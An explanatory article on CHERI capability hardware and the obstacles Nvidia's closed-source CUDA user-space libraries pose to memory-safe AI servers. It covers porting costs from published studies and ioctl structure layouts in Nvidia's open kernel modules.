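# Closed-source GPU drivers and the move to CHERI capability hardware

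## Why CHERI needs source code, and what lies between a program and an Nvidia GPU

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends processor instruction sets to replace ordinary memory pointers with *capabilities*, which are pointers that carry limits on their use. The hardware checks these limits. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began the project around 2010 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its first aim is memory safety for C and C++, languages in which a program can run past the end of an object and read or overwrite whatever comes next. Arm built an experimental CHERI processor and board, Morello, in 2022. Most current work targets RISC-V, an open instruction set.

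A program gets the full benefit of CHERI only after someone recompiles it from source. This requirement is awkward for servers that train and run large AI models, because they depend on Nvidia GPUs, and several large pieces of the software between an application and the GPU reach customers only as compiled binaries. These servers hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and an attacker who takes over a server's operating system can copy them. The privileged code on these servers does contain memory bugs. The security company Quarkslab found two in Nvidia's kernel modules (driver code that runs inside the operating system kernel), and Nvidia fixed them in October 2025.

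### Capabilities and tags

On an ordinary 64-bit processor, a pointer is just a number. Any instruction can produce one, and the processor will read or write at that address if the operating system has mapped it.

The *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the layout of a capability, which takes up 128 bits on a 64-bit CHERI machine. Half is the usual 64-bit address. The other half holds the bounds (the lowest and highest addresses the capability can reach) and the permissions (whether it allows loading, storing or fetching instructions). It also holds an object type, which lets software seal a capability so that its holder can pass it around but cannot alter or use it.

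One more bit, the *tag*, marks the capability as valid. Tags are stored outside the memory that programs can address, one for each aligned 128-bit slot, so ordinary code cannot write them. If ordinary data overwrites any part of a stored capability, the hardware clears its tag, and the next attempt to use that pointer raises an exception. An attacker who overflows a buffer can therefore overwrite a nearby pointer with an address of their choosing, but the program cannot use that address as a pointer because it has no tag.

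An address and two full-length bounds take up 192 bits before any permissions are added, as mohakchugh notes in *Fitting 192 Bits of Bounds Into 128*, and early CHERI capabilities were 256 bits long. The present format fits a capability into 128 bits by storing the bounds in a kind of floating-point notation, which is precise for small objects and coarser for large ones. Memory allocators therefore have to align and pad large allocations. A pointer to one allocation can never reach into another, but an overrun of a few bytes into the padding may not raise an exception.

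A program can make a valid capability only from another valid capability, and the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. If code could widen a capability, any function with a valid pointer to a ten-byte string could extend it to cover the whole address space. At boot, the processor gives the firmware capabilities for all of memory. The firmware then derives capabilities for the boot loader, the boot loader derives them for the hypervisor, and so on through the operating system to the application. Each stage can pass on no more rights than it has. Code can gain access to further capabilities when control passes to another protection domain, for instance through an interrupt, but this does not widen any capability. Machine-checked proofs establish these properties for CHERI-MIPS, the earliest version of the architecture.

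### What recompilation adds

CHERI hardware enforces the bounds on each pointer, but software has to set them. In a program compiled for CHERI, `malloc` restricts each pointer it returns to the memory it allocated. The compiler does the same for arrays on the stack, and the run-time linker does it for global variables. A program compiled for the base instruction set has no instructions for setting bounds. Its pointers are plain 64-bit addresses, which contain no information about where one object ends and the next begins.

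A CHERI processor can run two kinds of machine code. *Pure-capability code* uses a capability for every memory access, including those through hidden pointers that the compiler creates, such as return addresses. A *legacy binary* is a program compiled for the base instruction set with ordinary integer pointers. According to a talk by Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip, reported by Edge (2025) in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, the processor checks every load and store in a legacy binary against a single default capability for data, and every instruction fetch against another for code. The operating system can narrow these two capabilities to confine the program as a whole, but this does not stop an overflow from one object into its neighbour inside the program. Randal, Almatary and colleagues, in *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*, therefore treat recompilation as a requirement for existing software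 to benefit from CHERI, and support for legacy processes as a compatibility feature.

Hybrid code mixes the two, with the programmer marking selected pointers as capabilities and leaving the rest as integers. Watson and colleagues generally advise against it because it gives little or no memory protection.

Most C code compiles for CHERI with few changes or none. The trouble comes where a programmer has treated a pointer as an integer, as in this fragment:

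```c
struct request {
    uint64_t buf;            /* an address, kept as a plain integer */
};

char *p = malloc(64);        /* valid capability, bounds of 64 bytes */
struct request r;
r.buf = (uint64_t)p;         /* keeps the address, loses bounds and tag */

char *q = (char *)r.buf;     /* the right address, but no valid tag */
q[0] = 'x';                  /* ordinary processor: works. CHERI: exception */
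```

On a conventional 64-bit machine, the round trip through `uint64_t` is harmless. In pure-capability code, the integer can hold only the address, so `q` has the right address but no authority to access the memory there. CTSRD-CHERI's *Compile-time uncertainty on pointer types* warns that the same happens with `long` and `unsigned long`. Shaw's team found `unsigned long` used in place of pointers throughout the Linux kernel.

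The fix is to declare the field as `uintptr_t`, an integer type that is wide enough on CHERI to hold a whole capability. This one-word change doubles the field from 8 bytes to 16 and may shift everything after it in the structure. Any separately compiled code that reads the structure must use the new layout.

Moving a program to CHERI requires its source code for two reasons. First, a compiler uses declared types to tell pointers from integers, and compiled machine code has mostly lost that distinction. An 8-byte slot in a structure might hold an address, a length or a hash. Second, separately compiled pieces of code must share an *application binary interface* (ABI), a set of layout and calling rules. Pure-capability code and legacy code have pointers of different sizes, so a pure-capability program cannot call a legacy library directly. If even one library in the program is closed, somebody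 has to write a translation layer or leave the whole process in legacy form.

A legacy binary also has to match the base instruction set. Morello runs old Arm programs but not x86 ones, and so far only an initial sketch exists of how CHERI might fit x86. Nvidia packages its CUDA software for both Arm and x86 servers, according to its download pages.

### How a matrix multiplication reaches the GPU

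CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general computation on its GPUs. When a program written with PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning framework, multiplies two matrices already in GPU memory, PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library, for the arithmetic. One of the PyTorch functions that call Nvidia's library is in the file `CUDABlas.cpp` and appears in Supermodel Tools' *bgemm_internal_cublaslt Class*, an online listing of PyTorch's code. It handles batches of multiplications through cuBLASLt, the cuBLAS interface that offers Nvidia's newer tuning options.

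cuBLAS selects a GPU routine for the job. The library is, in the words of Nvidia's *CUBLAS Library*, an implementation of the standard linear algebra routines "on top of" the CUDA runtime, the library of everyday CUDA functions for copying data and starting work. The runtime in turn relies on `libcuda`, the user-space driver. This is a closed library inside the application's own process that turns requests into commands for the hardware. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, found that `libcuda` deals with most requests itself and goes to the operating system kernel only for operations that need its privileges, such as mapping memory.

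It makes those requests through *ioctl*, a general-purpose system call for sending commands to a driver. In *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, Fergus Finn counted 948 ioctl calls, nearly all of them one-time set-up, from a program that adds two vectors of about a million numbers each on an RTX 4090. That is a simpler job than ours, but a multiplication takes the same route below the CUDA runtime.

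The calls go to special files that the kernel modules provide. According to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for running CUDA inside a software sandbox, `/dev/nvidiactl` and the numbered files for each GPU lead to the main module, `nvidia.ko`, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` leads to a module that manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU. The main module creates the objects that `libcuda` needs and passes much of the work to the GSP firmware, a closed Nvidia program that runs on a small RISC-V processor inside the GPU.

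gVisor's engineers had to deal with a feature of these calls that also matters for CHERI. The data that accompanies an ioctl is often a structure containing pointers to further structures, and the sandbox has to copy the whole chain. Some calls pass the address of ordinary application memory, which the driver then pins in place for the GPU's use. On a CHERI system a program would ideally pass a capability here. The kernel could then use that capability and no other, which would stop a faulty or malicious request from steering it into memory that the caller never meant to offer. A legacy `libcuda` passes a bare 64-bit address, and the kernel has to decide for itself what authority to attach to it.

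Once the set-up is complete, the multiplication itself does not enter the kernel at all. During set-up the kernel module maps a small window of GPU registers into the application's process. `libcuda` then launches work as follows:

1. It writes commands into a region of memory called the pushbuffer. For Finn's program these included a 256-byte description of the job, with the number of threads, the location of the GPU code and the location of its arguments. For a multiplication the arguments would include the addresses of the matrices.
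2. It adds an 8-byte entry to a ring-shaped queue. The entry gives the address and length of the new commands.
3. It advances a counter that marks the end of the queue and writes the queue's identifier to a GPU register known as the doorbell.
4. The GPU fetches the queue entry and the commands by DMA (direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes host memory without the processor), runs the job, and writes a value to an agreed address to signal that it has finished.

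Because this path skips the kernel, even someone who can rebuild the kernel modules sees little of it. To observe it, Yan and colleagues modified Nvidia's published module so that, when it mapped the doorbell, it also set a hardware watchpoint on that address. Every write to the doorbell then stopped `libcuda` and returned control to the kernel, which could read the new commands before the GPU got them. Their first version did not fully work because the doorbell register always read back as zero, so they put a page of ordinary memory in its place, let `libcuda` write there, and forwarded the value to the real register.

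Recompiling the kernel modules for CHERI would therefore protect the set-up work but none of `libcuda`'s own memory accesses, which happen in the same address space as the application's data. Capabilities also don't limit the GPU's accesses, because they apply only to instructions run by the processor that implements CHERI, and the addresses in the pushbuffer are plain integers that the GPU interprets. Separate hardware, the IOMMU, restricts what the GPU can reach in host memory.

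Another component is the compiler for GPU code. cuBLAS ships with its routines already compiled, but programmers who write their own use `nvcc`, which runs a chain of other tools. One of them, `cicc`, translates the GPU part of the source into PTX, an intermediate language that does not depend on the GPU model, and another, `ptxas`, translates PTX into machine code for a particular generation of GPU. The driver also includes compiler libraries alongside `libcuda`, so that it can translate PTX when a program runs on a GPU newer than the program. Developers of the media framework GStreamer ran into a version mismatch between the toolkit and the driver when its *nvcodec* plugins would not start because the toolkit's compiler was newer than the installed `libcuda`.

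Compilers that generate code while a program runs are usually among the harder programs to port to CHERI, because they must be changed to emit capability instructions. Nvidia's is easier to port than most because its output runs on the GPU and needs no capabilities. Only the compiler itself, which runs on the host processor, would need recompiling.

### Who can recompile what

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

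| Component | Which processor runs it | Source published? | Licence | Who can recompile it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Host processor, inside the kernel | Yes, for the open version | MIT and GPLv2 | Anyone |
| `libcuda` (user-space driver) | Host processor, inside the application | No | Proprietary | Nvidia |
| CUDA runtime | Host processor, inside the application | No | Proprietary | Nvidia |
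| cuBLAS and cuDNN (neural-network routines) | Host processor and GPU | No | Proprietary | Nvidia |
| GPU code compiler | Host processor | No | Proprietary | Nvidia |
| NCCL (communication among GPUs) | Host processor and GPU | Yes | Apache 2.0; BSD in earlier open releases | Anyone with Nvidia's CUDA toolkit |
| GSP firmware | RISC-V core on the GPU | No | Proprietary | Nvidia |

Nvidia's current driver documentation lists five kernel modules, available in an open and a proprietary version that come from the same underlying source code. The proprietary version supports GPU generations from Turing to Hopper. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open version, so new AI servers run kernel modules whose source is published.

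When Nvidia published the kernel modules in 2022, it said that the user-mode components remained closed and shipped as prebuilt binaries. That is still the plainest statement about the closed rows, and nothing more recent contradicts it. The current documentation describes these components as identical whichever version of the modules is in use, and Nvidia's page of open-source projects lists the kernel modules, NCCL and CUTLASS (a collection of templates for writing fast GPU routines) but not `libcuda`, cuBLAS or cuDNN.

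Nvidia also requires the kernel modules and the user-space driver to come from the same release, and gVisor's engineers noted that Nvidia does not promise a stable interface between them. Someone who recompiles the modules for CHERI therefore has to keep the exact structure layouts that the matching closed `libcuda` uses in every release.

### NCCL

NCCL (pronounced "nickel") is the library that moves data among GPUs when a model is too large for one of them, or when many GPUs share the work of training. It is open source, though outdated lists of Nvidia's closed software often include it. Nvidia published the first version in 2015 and 2016 under the permissive BSD licence. It then shipped versions 2.0 to 2.2 only as compiled binaries, and published the source again with version 2.3 in September 2018. Open Se Cura's *The declaration-only header for NCCL*, a notice in a separate project that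 borrows from the library, records the BSD licence for version 2.18.1. Nvidia's *NCCL Release 2.29.7* records the change in that version to Apache 2.0, also a permissive licence. The current version is 2.32.7.

Nvidia has probably contributed to the mistaken belief that NCCL is closed source. Alongside NCCL's documentation, the company publishes the proprietary *NCCL Software License Agreement* (2026), dated January of that year, which bans reverse engineering of software supplied as object code. Anyone who read only that agreement would conclude that NCCL was closed. The documentation of NCCL's inner workings is also thin. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), a detailed study of version 2.19.1, opens with the complaint that the internals of this important open-source library remain "insufficiently documented".

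NCCL is open, but it depends on closed code both to build and to run. The build instructions in Nvidia's *NCCL* repository are a single `make` command, but they assume an installed CUDA toolkit, and the build uses `nvcc` to compile the parts of NCCL that run on the GPU. At run time, NCCL calls the CUDA runtime. For example, one fix in version 2.29.7 makes certain operations fall back to the runtime's `cudaMemcpyAsync` copying function. NCCL also allocates memory through `libcuda`'s cuMem functions. Nvidia's *NCCL Release 2.26.5* added a test for whether such allocations work in host memory, and disables them if they do not.

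Someone outside Nvidia could take NCCL's source today, fix any pointers it stores in integers, and compile the host-processor part as pure-capability code. But that code would have no pure-capability CUDA runtime or `libcuda` to call, and Nvidia has not published the source or a CHERI build of either one.

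## What porting to CHERI costs when the source is available

The extent to which closed code holds CHERI back depends partly on how hard porting is when the source is available. Several groups have ported open programs and counted the lines they changed, usually only a few in every ten thousand. These counts are a poor guide to how long the work took. The share of lines changed is higher for operating system kernels, the closest comparison for a GPU driver.

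### Applications and libraries

The largest count comes from Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*. They compiled the X11 window system, the Qt toolkit and the KDE desktop, about 6 million lines of C and C++, as pure-capability code. They changed roughly 1,600 lines, or 0.026%. The work took three staff-months, including a review of past vulnerabilities and sketches of how to split applications into compartments. The open-source projects accepted most of the fixes that were not specific to CHERI, so the CHERI developers do not have to keep reapplying them.

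The conditions were favourable. All three authors had helped develop CHERI and knew which C programming habits would cause trouble. They built on CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted to CHERI, and other people had already ported its system libraries. They left out Qt's web engine because JavaScript interpreters that generate machine code need much deeper changes. Morello boards had not yet shipped, so they ran everything in an emulator. They list limited dynamic testing among the study's weaknesses, which matters because lost tags often show up only when the program runs.

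Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, worked on real Morello hardware and came to CHERI as database researchers. They tried to port six database systems and got four of them working:

| Database system | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added / removed for CHERI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 / 9 | Works; only build settings changed |
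| Redis | 281,000 | 140 / 33 | Works |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 / 10 | Works; only build settings changed |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 / 3 | Works |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | No count given | Simple queries only |
| MySQL | 4.07 million | No count given | Not ported |

They also ported six data structures that databases commonly use, such as trees, hash tables and queues. The compiler handled most of this code by itself, but three kinds of problem needed fixing by hand:

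- **Alignment.** A capability has to start at a multiple of 16 bytes. Some structures pack pointers tightly, or space them out to suit the processor's cache, and their layouts no longer worked.
- **Bit manipulation.** Some code rounds a pointer up to a boundary by treating it as an integer and masking its lower bits, which loses the tag. The researchers replaced this code with CHERI's own alignment functions.
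- **Memory pools.** A program may allocate one large block and hand out pieces of it. Unless somebody adds code to narrow the bounds, each piece comes with a capability for the whole block.

The memory-pool problem is easy to miss because the program still compiles and runs, and an overflow from one piece of the pool into the next goes undetected. Fixing it is optional, so line counts are hard to compare. SQLite's allocator keeps its own records beside each allocation, and the 38-line port lets the allocator's pointers reach those records because restricting them would have required more changes.

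Five places in DuckDB's code assumed a pointer was 8 bytes long. DuckDB also did pointer arithmetic in ordinary integers and bundled a JSON library that passed pointers through an integer type. Even after fixing all of these, the researchers could run only simple queries.

MySQL failed because it uses OpenSSL for encryption, and the researchers reported that no pure-capability version of OpenSSL existed. This was probably true only of the Linux tools they were using, because by 2021 CheriBSD developers had adapted the OpenSSH daemon and the nginx web server, which both normally rely on OpenSSL. OpenSSL is also open source, so a team that needed MySQL badly enough could port the library itself, an option that developers whose program depends on `libcuda` would not have.

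### What the line counts leave out

The best evidence on the rest of the work comes from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which gave Morello boards to 15 teams from companies and universities. Each team spent up to 12 months porting software of its choice with some relevance to defence. The software included a smart camera, a Python interpreter, flight-control components for drones and an operating system kernel. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI.

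In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, Faily (2025) analysed the teams' final reports using grounded theory, in which a researcher labels passages of text and gradually groups the labels into themes. Faily attached 88 labels to 321 quotations. No new labels appeared after the twelfth report, which suggests that the list of problems is fairly complete for teams of this kind. The list does not rank the problems, and Faily chose not to use numerical measures because the projects differed too much in size and maturity. Faily did the labelling alone, though Dstl staff and two outside experts commented on early results.

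Faily sorted the obstacles into six types: dependencies, scarce knowledge of CHERI, missing development tools, reduced performance, an unstable platform, and technical debt (old assumptions in the code that now have to be fixed). These obstacles slowed the teams down, and many teams had to reduce the agreed scope of their projects. RSM UK's *CHERI Adoption and Diffusion Research* (2024), a study for the UK government, reports that nearly all of the same projects were "deemed successful". Both accounts can be true if success was measured against the reduced scope.

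A count of changed lines can leave out much of the work of porting. One team ported a library of 216,650 lines by writing 10 lines of build set-up and changing 39 others, about 0.02% of the total. But the team found that CMake, a widely used build tool, checks the size of a pointer to decide whether a machine is 32-bit or 64-bit, and did not handle 128-bit pointers. One dependency would not build because it referred to an old C++ compatibility library. The team was also working on an open-source middleware product whose developers were busy with their own overhaul and had little time for CHERI.

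Faily warns that the number of changed lines does not reflect the time spent finding them, which was sometimes long. Faily also expects code lower in the software stack to be harder to port.

Some teams also reported slower machine-learning inference, though Faily gives no figure, and one popular remote procedure call framework at times lost 35% of its throughput. Faily could not attribute the slowdowns to CHERI itself or to Morello's particular design. The CHERI Alliance replied in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* that the teams had used first-generation hardware and software, and put the average overhead in recent benchmarks at 3.8%. The Alliance is an industry body that promotes CHERI, but its point about the hardware is fair.

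Overhead also varies widely between programs, which an average doesn't show. On the same Morello hardware, Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured an average overhead of 5% for Redis and 53% for LevelDB, and found no change in SQLite's performance beyond normal variation. Programs that constantly follow and store pointers have the most overhead, because every pointer is twice as large. On a GPU server, the overhead would mainly affect the host code that prepares and launches the work.

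### Kernels and drivers

The CHERI Alliance describes porting most applications as a minor task, and supporting CHERI in an operating system as "significant work". *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this work using CheriBSD's development history. From 2013, CheriBSD's developers extended the kernel to run pure-capability programs, but left most of the kernel's own pointers as integers. Between late 2020 and mid-2021, they converted the kernel itself, which took seven calendar months. Including later commits, the conversion changed 16,850 lines, 16,511 of them in kernel code. The seven-month figure excludes the years of groundwork before it, and the paper does not say how many people were involved.

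They don't give the kernel's total size either, so there is no published percentage to compare with the desktop study's 0.026%. Witaszczyk (2025), in *Code-centered kernel compartmentalization in CheriBSD*, describes the kernel as having millions of lines. The developers changed about 0.8% of the lines if the kernel has 2 million, or about 0.17% if it has 10 million. Both rates are at least six times that of the desktop software.

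Much of this work was specific to the kernel's core. The developers had to represent virtual addresses as capabilities, make the kernel's allocators return pointers with proper bounds, and handle the new hardware exceptions. A typical FreeBSD driver sets up DMA through a shared set of kernel functions, and once the CheriBSD developers had converted those functions, most drivers needed only a few lines changed. Larger components need more changes. CheriBSD's version of OpenZFS, a file system with its own memory management and data formats, has about 500 lines of CHERI changes, including a fix for a field that stored a pointer in an integer type.

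A driver can also work on CHERI without being well protected. FreeBSD keeps all physical memory mapped in one region, and drivers use a macro called `PHYS_TO_DMAP` to turn a physical address into a pointer there. The macro isn't given the size of the memory the driver needs, so in CheriBSD it returns a capability for the entire region. The developers added a version limited to a single page, but by the time of the study they had converted only 107 of the 401 uses. A bug in a driver that still uses the original macro could expose any physical memory on the machine.

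Several defence teams saw CheriBSD's drivers crash the whole system because previously unnoticed FreeBSD bugs now raised CHERI exceptions that nothing handled. CHERI improves security by catching such bugs, but someone still has to find and fix each one before the driver is usable.

Li and colleagues also examined 439 past vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD and judged that CHERI, as CheriBSD's kernel now uses it, would block 35% of them. It would block 61% if the kernel also revoked capabilities to memory it has freed, which prevents the use of stale pointers. CheriBSD does this for applications but not inside the kernel, so the seven months of porting did not include it. The kernel allocates and frees memory so often that the overhead of revocation may be too high.

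Nvidia's published kernel modules would probably need more changes than an ordinary driver, because they manage a lot of memory themselves and exchange structures full of pointers with `libcuda`. Still, nothing in CheriBSD's history suggests that a competent team with the source couldn't port them.

### Where closed code ranks among the obstacles

If open code takes this little work to port, something other than the editing must be slowing CHERI's adoption. Two studies funded by the UK government have examined what it is.

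RSM UK, a consulting firm, concluded in 2024 that the barriers to adopting CHERI were "largely economic". Somebody has to pay for a new commercial processor and for adapting the software around it, and few customers value security enough to pay for this. RSM UK estimated that developing a high-end Arm processor takes 200 to 300 engineer-years. It also called the need to update existing software a key barrier, which grows with the size of the codebase and the complexity of its ecosystem. It therefore expected the first adopters to be makers of small embedded devices, who often have little existing code to port.

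The second study, the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), lists the main barriers to adoption as limited production silicon, fragmented toolchains, skills shortages, gaps in certification, incomplete standards and limited commercial demand. That April, Finney presented an interim list in *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026) that also put silicon first, including chips that can run Linux, and listed the Linux ecosystem separately. The Alliance reports that software is now maturing faster than hardware, and that most organisations still work with prototypes, development boards or processors simulated on programmable chips.

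Neither RSM UK's conclusions nor the Alliance's summary names closed third-party software as a barrier. RSM UK comes closest when discussing phones, where a new operating system would have to keep running everything already in the app stores, much of which is closed. It also notes that telecoms companies would have to persuade each of their suppliers to plan for CHERI. The telecoms companies' contracts already oblige suppliers to keep rebuilding code to fix problems, so a customer with a contract like that could get closed code recompiled without seeing the source. Faily briefly mentions commercial dependencies, but both detailed examples of dependency trouble concern open-source software.

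I would not read this silence as evidence that closed code is unimportant for AI servers.

The studies mostly reached people in markets where few products depend on CUDA. RSM UK examined phones, telecoms equipment, embedded systems, defence and cars, and the Alliance's list of promising sectors is similar. RSM UK's survey also had a low response rate, and many of its interviewees already belonged to the government programme that had funded CHERI's development. *Introducing the CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (Finney, 2026) describes a mixture of public sources, technical developments and contact with stakeholders, which also favours people who are already involved. The defence teams chose their own software, and a team whose product depended on a library it could not recompile had a strong reason to choose something else.

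People also report only the obstacles they have already reached. No CHERI processor is suitable for a large server yet, so nobody has tried to install eight Nvidia GPUs in one and run into the closed `libcuda`. The shortage of silicon tops the list partly because people encounter it first. Closed libraries could move up the list quickly once a suitable processor exists, but surveys taken today cannot show how far.

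The surveys show that CHERI has many problems unrelated to closed code, and CheriBSD's software collection suggests the same. CheriBSD offers more than 10,000 packages built as memory-safe code and more than 26,000 built the ordinary way, nearly all from publicly available source. Some of the packages missing from the memory-safe set need substantial porting work, others depend on a library or language runtime that does, and probably nobody has been interested enough to try porting many of the rest. Anyone can recompile AMD's largely open GPU software without AMD's permission, which offers a chance to see whether GPU code also goes unported when its source is available.

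## Nvidia's published kernel modules

Nvidia's kernel modules have more power over the machine than any of its other software on the host processor, and outsiders can already recompile them. Their public headers show where a CHERI port would be easy and where the closed libraries would hinder it.

### What Nvidia released

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source of its Linux kernel modules with driver release R515. Anyone can reuse the code under either the MIT licence or version 2 of the GPL. The MIT option is useful for CHERI work because FreeBSD and its relatives, including CheriBSD, avoid GPL code in their kernels.

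Nvidia described the code as ready for production on Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs, and as alpha quality on desktop and workstation cards. Owners of older GPUs had to keep using the closed modules. In the year before the release, Nvidia had moved much of the driver's work into the closed GSP firmware, so the published source covers less than the old driver did.

The closed modules stayed the default at first, and Nvidia's documentation for release 525 still lists them that way. Armstrong (2024) announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that the installers would choose the open modules from release R560 onwards. Only the open modules work with Blackwell GPUs and with Grace Hopper systems, which join an Arm processor to a GPU.

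Some features also require the open modules. According to Nvidia's current documentation, one of these is Confidential Computing, a mode that shields data in a virtual machine and its GPU from the host's operating system. A company that uses this mode to protect model weights therefore already runs kernel modules whose source code anyone can read.

### Five modules in two layers

| Module | What it does | Has a part independent of the operating system? |
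|---|---|---|
| `nvidia.ko` | Controls the GPU, creates the objects that `libcuda` asks for, passes work to the GSP firmware | Yes |
| `nvidia-uvm.ko` | Manages memory shared between CPU and GPU | No |
| `nvidia-modeset.ko` | Sets up displays | Yes |
| `nvidia-drm.ko` | Connects the driver to Linux's graphics system | No |
| `nvidia-peermem.ko` | Lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly | No |

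A server that only runs CUDA needs the first two, and one in a cluster often needs the last as well. A CHERI port for AI servers could leave the display modules until later.

The source tree has two main directories. `src` holds the code that does not depend on the operating system, which makes up most of `nvidia.ko`. `kernel-open` holds a thinner layer that translates between this code and Linux, plus the modules that exist only for Linux. The Linux layer includes `conftest.sh`, a script of more than 7,000 lines that compiles small test programs to detect which functions the installed kernel offers and what arguments they take.

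Nvidia built the driver this way to share code across operating systems and products. As a result, the code doesn't follow Linux's design conventions, and Nvidia said in 2022 that it was not a candidate for inclusion in the main Linux kernel. However, the split makes the driver easier to port to CHERI. The large common part gets its memory and other services through a limited set of functions, so a port to CheriBSD could replace the Linux layer and keep most of the rest. A developer has already ported the driver to Haiku, an open-source desktop operating system, in a similar way.

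### Why the versions have to match

Nvidia published the modules without changing `libcuda` or the rest of its closed software. The modules, the closed software and the GSP firmware must all come from the same release. To build the modules from source, a user installs the driver package with an option that omits the kernel modules, then compiles and installs source with exactly the same version number. One of the ioctls compares version strings.

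`NVOS21_PARAMETERS`, the structure a program uses to ask the driver to create an object, shows what can go wrong otherwise. A copy of Nvidia's *nvos.h* with a 2022 copyright date puts the result code, `status`, at byte 24. A July 2024 snapshot of gVisor's *frontend.go* (2023), which lists the ioctls and structures the sandbox handles, has a later layout, with the size of some additional parameters at byte 24 and `status` at byte 28.

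Both versions of the request are 32 bytes long because the new field fills what used to be padding. A mismatched library and module would therefore use the same request size but different layouts. An old library would read the result from the wrong place, and if it found a zero there, it would treat the request as successful.

Nvidia can make changes like this freely because it ships both sides together.

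### Starting a pure-capability build

The first requirement is a pure-capability kernel, because a kernel and its modules have to share an ABI. The developer would need either a pure-capability Linux or a CheriBSD version of the Linux layer.

The second is a build system that applies the right compiler flags everywhere. *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module Source*, by solbjorn, describes a version of this problem without CHERI. Release 530.41.03 of the modules would not build and run properly on solbjorn's customised Linux kernel, so solbjorn moved the code under `src` into the kernel's own build system, where it received the same flags as everything else. Nvidia's code could then use the kernel's hardening options, including one that shuffles the order of fields in structures.

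A CHERI build must likewise compile every file with the flag that selects pure-capability code. Otherwise, some parts of a module would use small pointers and others large ones. solbjorn describes the fork as imperfect but a start, and it shows that one outsider can rebuild the modules for a kernel with unusual layouts.

### One ioctl structure, before and after

Nvidia uses the type `NvP64` for pointers that cross an interface. Debian's copy of Nvidia's *nvtypes.h* header defines it as `void *` on 64-bit machines. In pure-capability code, that definition makes an `NvP64` field a 16-byte capability, aligned to 16 bytes, instead of an 8-byte pointer.

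The table applies this to the newer version of `NVOS21_PARAMETERS`. The sizes follow from the field types and C's layout rules.

| Field | Contents | Bytes now | Bytes in pure-capability code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hRoot` | Number of the client making the request | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| `hObjectParent` | Number of the parent object | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| `hObjectNew` | Number for the new object | 8–11 | 8–11 |
| `hClass` | Kind of object | 12–15 | 12–15 |
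| `pAllocParms` | Pointer to parameters for that kind of object | 16–23 | 16–31 |
| `paramsSize` | Size of those parameters | 24–27 | 32–35 |
| `status` | Result code | 28–31 | 36–39 |
| Padding | | None | 40–47 |
| Total size | | 32 | 48 |

The closed `libcuda` would still send 32-byte requests. A kernel module using the larger layout would read the old pointer, the parameter size and the status together as one capability. That capability would have no valid tag, and the module would try to read the remaining fields from beyond the end of the request.

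Linux would probably detect the mismatch before that, because an ioctl's command number normally includes the size of its structure. Linux GVM, an outside tool, builds the number for this request in the standard way from the letter F, the code `0x2B` and the structure's size. A 32-byte structure gives `0xC020462B`, and a 48-byte one gives `0xC030462B`.

The second number is already the size of another structure. The driver accepts two structures for this request, and the longer one, `NVOS64_PARAMETERS`, adds a pointer to a set of requested access rights and takes up 48 bytes on today's machines. The driver tells the two apart by size, so a module serving both old and new programs could mistake the widened short form for the existing long one. It would also have to check whether the calling program was a legacy binary.

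The general control request also grows, from 32 bytes to 48, and the memory allocation and mapping requests, which include a file descriptor, grow from 56 to 80. Debian's copy of *nv-ioctl.h* contains a wrapper for requests too large for the usual command format. The wrapper holds little more than a command, a size and a pointer, and it doubles from 16 bytes to 32.

The practical solution is to keep the 8-byte field for requests from `libcuda` and have the kernel turn the address into a capability limited to the calling process's memory. Nvidia's header already does something similar in 32-bit builds, where it defines `NvP64` as a 64-bit integer so that 32-bit and 64-bit code can share a layout.

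But changing `NvP64` into an integer everywhere would break pointers that never leave the kernel, because Nvidia uses the type for those too. For example, an Nvidia header hosted by DragonFly BSD uses it to give the shared-memory module a pointer to one of the main module's internal memory records. That pointer should become a capability. The person doing the port would have to split the uses of `NvP64` into two types, one for addresses from legacy programs and one for kernel pointers.

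Nvidia has also designed a request format with no embedded pointers, in which the additional parameters directly follow the header. Using this format would avoid much of the trouble, but only Nvidia can change the format that `libcuda` sends.

### Pointers that pass through integers

The same header defines `NvUPtr`, which Nvidia describes as a pointer-sized unsigned integer. On a 64-bit build it is an ordinary 64-bit integer, so converting a pointer to `NvUPtr` and back loses the tag. One of Nvidia's macros does exactly this:

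```c
/* now */
typedef NvU64 NvUPtr;
#define NV_PTR_TO_NvP64(n) (NvP64)(NvUPtr)(n)   /* tag lost here */

/* for CHERI */
typedef uintptr_t NvUPtr;                       /* macro now keeps the tag */
```

Changing one line repairs every use of this macro, as well as functions such as `nv_vm_map_pages`, which maps pages into the kernel's address space and returns their location as an `NvUPtr`. Another macro, `NvP64_PLUS_OFFSET`, needs a small rewrite because it converts a pointer to a 64-bit integer before adding to it. A third macro already uses `uintptr_t` and should work as it is.

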